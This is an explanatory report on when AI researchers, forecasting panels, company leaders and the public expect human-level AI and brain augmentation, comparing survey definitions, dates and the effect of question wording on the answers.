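# When experts and the public expect strong AI and brain augmentation, and whether distant dates lead people to stop thinking about them

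## What counts as strong AI and brain augmentation, and what does a timeline state?

Strong AI, or human-level AI, is artificial intelligence that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Brain augmentation is technology that raises a healthy person's mental abilities above their normal level. For decades researchers have asked experts, and sometimes the public, when such technologies will arrive. The answers matter to anyone deciding how early to prepare, such as a ministry planning its schools or a student choosing a career.

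Discussion of these forecasts often assumes that experts put both technologies far off and that this distance leads people to stop thinking about them. Surveys can settle much of what experts believe, but it is harder to establish whether a distant date turns attention away, because people may neglect a technology for other reasons, such as doubt that it will ever work. The link is still plausible. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who explains that before ChatGPT, "long timelines" meant that there was no sign of human-level AI arriving within 30 years and therefore no reason yet to work on controlling it. That is a deliberate judgement about priorities rather than a lapse of attention. Construal level theory in psychology offers a possible explanation for such a lapse. It holds that people think of distant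 events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms.

### Strong AI

Philosophers also use "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Forecasters mostly leave that question aside and judge a machine by what it can do. The AI industry usually calls strong AI in the forecasters' sense artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition "all the intellectual work people can do" is too vague to put a date on, so each survey team sets its own threshold, and the thresholds differ a good deal.

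*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has led. The surveys use two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents set aside work for which being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and judge feasibility, not adoption. FAOL could therefore arrive while people still held most jobs, provided machines could do all of them.

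Full automation of labour (FAOL) does not require economic deployment under the wording of the survey question, although its name suggests that it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) wrongly describes FAOL as requiring deployment. Language models mostly drafted that report, under human review, for the policy research organisation RAND. Grace and colleagues regard FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as nearly the same event, and were surprised that respondents date them decades apart.

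Other teams have defined HLMI less demandingly. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the term for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, defines it as machines that outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Dates for "HLMI" from two surveys may therefore refer to machines with different abilities.

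The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys, has a more detailed threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 levels of performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
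- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

LEAP's definition of AGI is stricter than HLMI in some respects and looser in others. The system has to be on the market and outperform very good professionals. But it may cost more than they do and fail at a tenth of their tasks. Unlike HLMI, it also doesn't need a body or the ability to install the wiring in a house. Panelists forecast the year by which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than the year it arrives.

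The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects rather than its abilities. Sarma and colleagues trace it to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later forecasters made this measurable, for instance as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The term is also used loosely. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang presented "transformative AI" to participants as a cause of job loss.

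| Term | Work covered | Human standard | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, physical work included | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Most professions | A typical human | None |
| HLMI (*High-level machine intelligence*) | Almost all economically relevant tasks | The median human at each task | None |
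| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times human cost |
| Transformative AI (Sarma and colleagues) | No list of tasks; an economic or social change of historic size | None | None |

Some disagreement about dates comes from mixing up stages. Sarma and colleagues separate three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is then widely used in products and workplaces; and it measurably changes the economy or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Past gaps between stages have been long. For example, productivity gains across US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster,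 and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, so the old gaps may be a poor guide.

Some definitions come from outside surveys. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's range and level of cognitive skill with a well-educated adult's. It gives a score, so a system can partly meet the definition. This suits a threshold that isn't sharp. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to climb through it, but once they are in the mist they can't say at which step they entered. He thinks the haze has already begun, and mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* arguing that current systems already qualify, though he sets the bar somewhat higher.

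### Brain augmentation

Whether an intervention counts as therapy or augmentation depends on where the person starts. In 2003 the US President's Council on Bioethics described therapy as treatment that aims to restore people with a known disease, disability or impairment to a normal state. It described enhancement as intervention in the normal workings of body and mind to improve natural abilities. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* quotes this contrast and calls it the most useful rule of thumb.

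An implant that restores a lost ability is therapy, however advanced it is. For example, a stroke might leave a man paralysed and unable to speak. Electrodes in his brain could pick up the activity that accompanies his attempts at speech, and a computer could turn it into words. An implant that lets a healthy student remember twice as much of what she reads is brain augmentation, because she had no deficit to repair. The same implant would be therapy for a patient with dementia.

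Both implants are brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a computer by reading its signals or sending signals to it. *Neurotechnologies for Human Augmentation* (Valeriani, Ayaz and colleagues, 2021) recounts that researchers traditionally used such interfaces as aids, for example to let locked-in patients communicate. More recent work also targets memory and attention. Not every brain-computer interface augments its user, and *Cognitive Enhancement* lists other methods that might augment the brain without one, including stimulant drugs, magnetic stimulation through the skull and genetic modification.

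The field's terms blur the line between treating patients and enhancing healthy people. Lebedev, Opris and Casanova (2018), in *Augmentation of Brain Function*, use "augmentation" for improvements in both groups. Hanslmayr (2024), in *The promises and challenges of neurotechnology to improve human health and cognition*, defines neurotechnology as devices that connect with the nervous system to augment or restore its function. A prediction that millions will use neurotechnology by some date may therefore come true through hearing implants alone, without any healthy person being enhanced.

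Hearing implants also show a weakness in the definition. *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs* points out that a cochlear implant is therapy only if deafness is seen as a deficit, and is otherwise enhancement. The paper adds that "enhancement", understood broadly, amounts to learning, aided by things like printed books and computers, and then seems neither new nor problematic. In this report, brain augmentation means changing what the brain itself can do, so consulting a chatbot does not count.

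Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. It differs from strong AI and augmentation as most people picture them. Developers train today's AI systems on data instead of copying a person's brain, and augmentation would add abilities to a living brain instead of creating a separate digital copy. Emulations that were fast and cheap enough would still meet the definitions of both HLMI and FAOL, which set no condition on how a machine works.

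### What a timeline states

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. A full timeline gives a probability for each year, though people often give only a single date. If F(y) is the probability that strong AI arrives by the end of year y, then F never decreases over time, and the probability that strong AI arrives during year y is F(y) − F(y − 1).

Imagine a forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives these figures:

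F(2032) = 10%, F(2048) = 50%, F(2100) = 90%.

Her median date is 2048, which means she gives strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. She gives a 10% chance to arrival in the next six years and another 10% to arrival after 2100 or not at all, so her 80% interval, from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs for 68 years. The median is not the year she thinks most likely. If she spreads her probability evenly within each period, every year from 2033 to 2048 gets 2.5 percentage points and every later year up to 2100 gets about 0.8, so 2048 is no more likely than 2035.

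Someone who hears only "2048" misses nearly all of this. A planner who treated 2048 as a due date and began work in 2040 would, by her own figures, run a 30% risk of starting too late. Real forecasts are lopsided in the same way. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, of when systems will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "four years" to mean "between three and five".

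LEAP's date for AGI is a conditional median. Panelists first give the probability that the event happens before 2100 and then say when they expect it, assuming that it does. Our forecaster gives 90% by 2100, so her conditional median falls where F reaches half of that, 45%, in about 2046. This date can get earlier if she becomes more doubtful that the technology will ever come. If she cut her figure for 2100 to 60% and kept her earlier figures, her plain median would stay at 2048, but her conditional median would move from about 2046 to 2040.

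Survey teams rarely collect a full probability curve from each respondent. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The median date they publish is therefore the median of the combined forecast and may not match any respondent's view.

### Who answers the surveys

"Experts" covers several groups. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues recruited 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues caution that these respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape the field.

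Mixed panels have less of that technical depth but cover more fields. Of the 170 people who told Müller and Bostrom their discipline, 107 were computer scientists, 20 were philosophers and 14 came from psychology or cognitive science. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that LEAP's 339 experts were deliberately selected as the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists.

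LEAP also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency; the others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They built that record on geopolitical questions, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

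The public is the least uniform group. Among the 2,000 Americans in the 2018 survey, 195 had a degree in computer science or engineering. In another 2018 study, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the "non-experts" were readers of a news article about AI, so they had already shown some interest in the subject.

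## When do AI experts expect human-level AI?

The typical AI expert still expects human-level AI to be more than a decade away, but much closer than experts thought ten years ago. In December 2024, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, compared with 2061 for a similar group in 2016. In spring 2026, the LEAP panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Heads of the leading AI companies mostly name years before 2030.

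### Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Early polls were small and drew on people with a special interest in the subject. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, which asked when there would be a 50% chance that human-level machine intelligence exists. The median answer was 2050. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran a larger survey of four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They sent 549 invitations and received 170 replies.

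The combined median in that survey was 2040 for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050. Attendees of AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 replies, and they probably already thought AGI was within reach. The 2050 date may be a better guide to what leading researchers believed at the time, although it comes from only 29 people.

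The AI Impacts surveys, led by Katja Grace, instead invite everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they think of AGI. The 2016 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 352 researchers replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. The survey also set a higher threshold for HLMI than Müller and Bostrom did.

Two other surveys produced almost the same date. Toby Walsh surveyed AI researchers in 2017 using the easier "most professions" threshold, and their median was also 2061. The easier threshold did not produce an earlier date, which is a first sign that researchers' answers depend only loosely on the exact definition. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a combined forecast of 2060, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that they reworded many of the questions, including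 the definition of HLMI. Zhang's team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. The respondents' combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and again in October 2023, with 2,778. Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and the year by which they gave it a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. Grace and colleagues recruited from six venues in 2023, up from two, but they found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider recruitment doesn't seem to explain the change.

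The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. The figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The median date was 2042 for HLMI and still far later, 2098, for full automation of labour (FAOL). A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same survey date and a matching response rate of about a tenth.

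| Survey | When asked | Respondents | Response rate | Threshold | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI researchers | – | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 | 44 |
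| Zhang and colleagues | Late 2019 | 296 AI researchers | 17% | Every or almost every task | 2060 | 41 |
| Grace and colleagues | June–August 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | 10% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 |

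The response rate in the AI Impacts series has halved since 2016, which matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary on an online forum, suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk would not bother to open the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for such bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But this kind of check can only compare traits known for everyone invited, such as where they work, so it can't show whether people who expect HLMI soon are more likely to answer.

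Another bias probably has the opposite effect. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey recruits. If company staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a complete survey of the field would have produced a date earlier than 2042. The 2042 forecast was also 21 months old when it was published, a long time in a field whose forecast had moved by 13 years between the previous two surveys.

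Researchers disagree more than a single date suggests. Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual forecasts beside the combined one, and the individual curves cover almost the whole range from near-certainty within a decade to very little chance this century. The statistical error around the combined curve shrank between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues attribute this to the larger sample and warn that it does not mean researchers agreed more. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents who took their first degree in Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

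### The date has moved faster than the calendar

Forecasters who learn only that the technology has not arrived yet should move their date later. The imaginary forecaster from the previous section gave strong AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2032 and had a median of 2048. Suppose 2032 ended without strong AI and she had learnt nothing else. Her new median would be the year by which she had originally given a 55% chance, which is the first 10% plus half of the remaining 90%. Her original forecast added only about 0.8 percentage points a year after 2048, so that year is about 2055. Her median wait would be no shorter than it had been six years earlier.

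The date AI researchers expect for HLMI has moved the opposite way. In the 2016 survey the wait was 45 years, to 2061, and in the 2024 survey it was 18. About eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys. The other 19 reflect a change in what researchers believed, or in which researchers answered.

Nearly all of the change came after the summer of 2022. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six. It then moved 13 years closer by October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five by December 2024. The drop between 2022 and 2023 is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities and found a p-value of 0.0001.

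It is less clear what the respondents were reacting to. The same surveys asked about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the tasks moved later. Of the 18 tasks that also appeared in 2016, 15 had a later expected date in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one.

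The survey method partly explains this. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates had little room to fall. The team also kept every task from the 2016 list, even those AI had arguably mastered by then, and respondents asked how many years a task would take could hardly give a date in the past. Still, it is odd that the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years closer while the dates for the tasks leading to it barely changed. Perhaps many respondents base their HLMI date on a general impression of the field's progress, which ChatGPT changed for almost everyone, rather than on when they expect AI to master particular skills.

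The AI Impacts survey series does not show experts always placing human-level AI the same number of years ahead, as some have long suspected. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions which found that forecasters tended to say 15 to 25 years no matter when they were asked, though it rested on limited data. The two latest AI Impacts results, 24 and 18 years, fall within that range, so the next surveys will be a better test.

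### Panels and polls in 2026

In a more recent survey, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

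LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it is not directly comparable with the researchers' 2042. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. It reaches 50% in about 2057. This rough conversion treats medians from separate questions as if one person had given them, so 2057 could easily be a few years out, but the gap between LEAP and the researchers is clearly wider than eight years.

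That gap is surprising, because LEAP's panelists answered 16 months after the researchers, during which AI improved a great deal, and LEAP's AGI does not have to do physical work. LEAP's definition is stricter than HLMI in other ways, which could explain the gap. Its panel also includes many economists and policy specialists, who may give more weight to practical obstacles, and question wording alone can shift dates by decades.

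Unlike the AI Impacts series, LEAP can follow the same people over time. It had not asked for an AGI date before, but in the summer of 2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, and it repeated the question nine months later. Answers were on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over those nine months of fast AI progress, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level.

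Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, are much earlier. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says the site's users continually revise their answers, so the forecasts react quickly to news. One question asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In late 2022, the economist Max Roser reported a median of about 2040 and noted that users had brought their forecast forward by roughly a decade that spring. By 26 July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. The expected wait had fallen from about 18 years to about six in less than four years. For a weaker version of general AI, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median of August 2028.

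The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts differ partly because their thresholds differ. Metaculus counts a system as general if it passes a set of tests, including assembling a complicated model car and holding a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. A system could pass all of these demanding tests and still be unable to replace a good lawyer or engineer. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so those who forecast AGI are probably more interested in AI than the average forecaster.

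A poll by the news outlet Cybernews produced the earliest dates. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 103 AI researchers answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. AGI already exists according to 22.3% of respondents, while 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The median answer therefore falls in the three-to-five-year band, or around 2030.

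This poll is weak evidence by itself. With 103 people, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and nothing suggests that the sample was random. Anyone who had contributed to an AI paper could count as a researcher, including people whose papers had not been peer reviewed. The definition is far looser than LEAP's, since "a wide range" of tasks could describe a good chatbot. The poll does show that a fair number of people who publish on AI think AGI already exists, if the term is defined modestly enough.

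### Why some experts expect a long wait

The most common technical reason for expecting later dates is a belief that today's methods will not be enough. A survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had 475 respondents, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training similar systems with more data and computing power, which has driven much of the progress since 2020. If scaling stops producing improvements, further progress will depend on new ideas, and it is hard to predict when those will come.

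In October 2026, 52.4% of researchers in the Cybernews poll still said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech. Another 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and only 19.4% were confident that they were.

People who doubt current methods do not always give a late date. Two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents said AGI exists or will exist within five years, and just over half said it needs a breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample said both. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened. The AAAI result is therefore weaker evidence for distant dates than it first appears, because its respondents were judging a method rather than naming a year.

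Experts' dates are also late because the definitions are strict. HLMI requires machines to be able to do every task, so it arrives only when they master the hardest one. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave 33 of 39 listed tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to take longest included installing the electrical wiring in a house and solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A researcher who expects superb AI programmers by 2030 could still give a date of 2060 for HLMI because they expect robots to have trouble wiring old houses until then.

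Others doubt that strong test results carry over into real work. Even *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper that takes seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive very soon, acknowledges that AI can do well on benchmarks without making people more productive. It adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

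Politics could also delay AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* notes that AGI's development depends on regulation and possible moratoria as well as on technology. The AI Impacts surveys partly exclude such delays from their HLMI date because respondents must assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. A researcher who thinks that governments will halt the most advanced projects could therefore honestly answer 2040 while expecting a much later date.

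### Why others expect it soon

Researchers' experience in their own areas gives some support for an early date. In 2023, 60% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said the first half. Grace and colleagues also asked how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is sooner than the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and it doesn't account for the acceleration most of them reported.

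One weakness of this calculation is that it covers one area at a time. A translation specialist might correctly report that machines translate nearly as well as humans without knowing how soon they could run a building site. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a given fraction of the way to human performance.

The stronger argument for early dates is that AI may speed up its own development. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, companies could run thousands of them at once to build better systems, which would do the research faster still. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Some staff at leading companies leave all their coding to AI. The paper cites tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028,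 AI could automate research projects that last months.

The timing of human-level AI depends heavily on whether AI research is easier or harder to automate than other work. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do the jobs of truck drivers and shop salespeople well before those of surgeons and AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues for nearly the opposite order, because AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have the data and a strong commercial reason to automate it. If that is right, survey respondents may have predicted HLMI too late because they assumed that human researchers would have to do most of the work. But choosing what to investigate and noticing when a result is wrong could remain difficult to automate long after AI can write all the code.

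Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to an autonomous developer of AI, but disagreed about what would happen after that and when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. With only 25 interviews, this difference is only suggestive, but it fits the concern that surveys of published authors miss many of the people who expect the fastest progress.

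In the AI Impacts surveys, Grace's team asked researchers about the argument that a feedback loop, in which AI does nearly all research and development, could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in both 2022 and 2023 thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. The question concerned the period after HLMI, so the answers are little evidence of how much sooner the loop might bring HLMI.

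### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates than the expert panels. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarised LEAP's first report on his blog, writes that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The average LEAP expert gave only a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely resemble the panel's "rapid progress" scenario.

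These statements are hard to compare with surveys because company leaders rarely give probabilities and often use their own definitions. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. The 2026 date is the early end of a range, so it isn't comparable to LEAP's median.

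Secondhand lists of predictions can make the dates look firmer than they are. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* gives 2027–2029 for OpenAI's Sam Altman and cites a 2024 blog post. In his best-known essay from 2024, *The Intelligence Age*, Altman named no year and wrote that superintelligence might be possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from publication would be March 2030. The same table gives 2028–2030 for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and so had no company to promote.

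Company leaders have information that outsiders lack, including results from unreleased models. They also have to attract investors and staff, and promising AGI in three years does that better than promising it in thirty. Their early dates therefore deserve some weight, but less than they would without that incentive.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also gives early dates, though it has no product to sell. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, not the 2027 that many readers took the title to predict, and he later moved it to 2030, as Ord reports. He made this change during a period when AI researchers as a group had been moving their dates earlier.

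The forecasts disagree mainly about the next few years. Kokotajlo's 80% interval still runs past 2050. LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. In 2023, AI researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, with a median date of 2047.

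## Why do similar survey questions give dates decades apart?

AI researchers give very different dates for human-level AI depending on the question's wording. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI). They asked others, chosen at random from the same pool, when machines could do every occupation (full automation of labour, or FAOL). The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

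Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers are unlikely to have had in mind two events 69 years apart. That gap is also more than three times the 19-year shift in the HLMI date since 2016.

### Every task or every occupation

All four AI Impacts surveys have produced this gap. The 2024 dates below come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues.

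| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | – | – | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates were only ten years apart at the 10% level in 2023. The gap widens at higher probabilities because many people who were asked about occupations (FAOL) expect a very long wait. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that one large group put the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 near zero, while another put it near 100%. The published date of 2116 falls between these groups and represents neither well. Opinion on HLMI is not split in this way.

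Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, and according to Portfolio the survey team still could not fully explain it in 2026. One of the two differences they mention between the questionnaires is that only people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people asked about FAOL could allow for wars or bans.

This can't be the main cause. Adamczewski reports that, under the original method, FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, when HLMI has already passed 50%. If the two are the same event, respondents would have to believe that disruption will prevent at least three-fifths of the successes that would otherwise happen by 2051. Few researchers are likely to expect that much disruption.

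The other difference, what respondents were asked beforehand, is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, they estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, shop salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to suggest an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Someone who has just thought about automating a mathematician's job probably has a harder problem in mind than someone who reads the words "every task" with no preparation. A survey team could test this by asking about FAOL without the earlier questions.

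A post about the 2016 results on the blog Slate Star Codex offers a similar idea. Researchers expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel after 26 years and do AI research after 80. The post suggests that researchers know from daily experience how complicated their own work is, but imagine novel-writing only vaguely. It also points out that this does not explain everything, because respondents expected AI research to be the last of the listed jobs to be automated, yet put full automation more than 40 years later. Either they had an even harder job in mind or they answered inconsistently.

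Some respondents may also have misread FAOL as requiring deployment. Sarma and colleagues made that mistake in a long review, and a researcher who finishes the whole survey in 15 minutes could make it too.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that selective reporting contributes to the impression that researchers expect human-level AI around mid-century.

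### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question has a large effect on the answers even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach each one. They gave the other half fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the probability that HLMI would arrive within each. Both formats produce three points on the same curve of probability over time, so they should lead to the same date.

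When respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, the combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years, or about 2040. When they gave a probability for each fixed year, it reached 50% in 34 years, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two results.

The raw answers, which Adamczewski sets out, show the same pattern. When the team asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance, the median answer was 20. When it asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the median was only 30%, and it did not reach 50% until the question about 40 years. The answers about shop sales work were similar. The median probability given for 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of those asked for the year of a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

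Neither analysis explains why. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, although respondents could write "never" and some did. A question about the next ten years doesn't imply this, and a cautious person can enter a low number.

This effect makes the dates less trustworthy, but it affects comparisons over time less, because the survey team has used both formats in every round. In 2023, even the respondents asked about fixed years expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The format therefore does not explain the recent move towards earlier dates.

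### Definitions, regions and respondents

Stricter definitions should produce later dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date of 2040, while the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which used a stricter definition, gave later dates. According to Slate Star Codex, the definition could explain the difference, but the choice of respondents explains it better, since many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from AGI conferences.

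Toby Walsh's survey supports that reading, because its definition was also looser than that of AI Impacts, yet its date was no earlier. But comparisons like these can't isolate the effect of the definition, because the surveys also took place in different years and reached different people. To measure that effect, a survey team has to assign definitions at random within one survey, as AI Impacts does with HLMI and FAOL.

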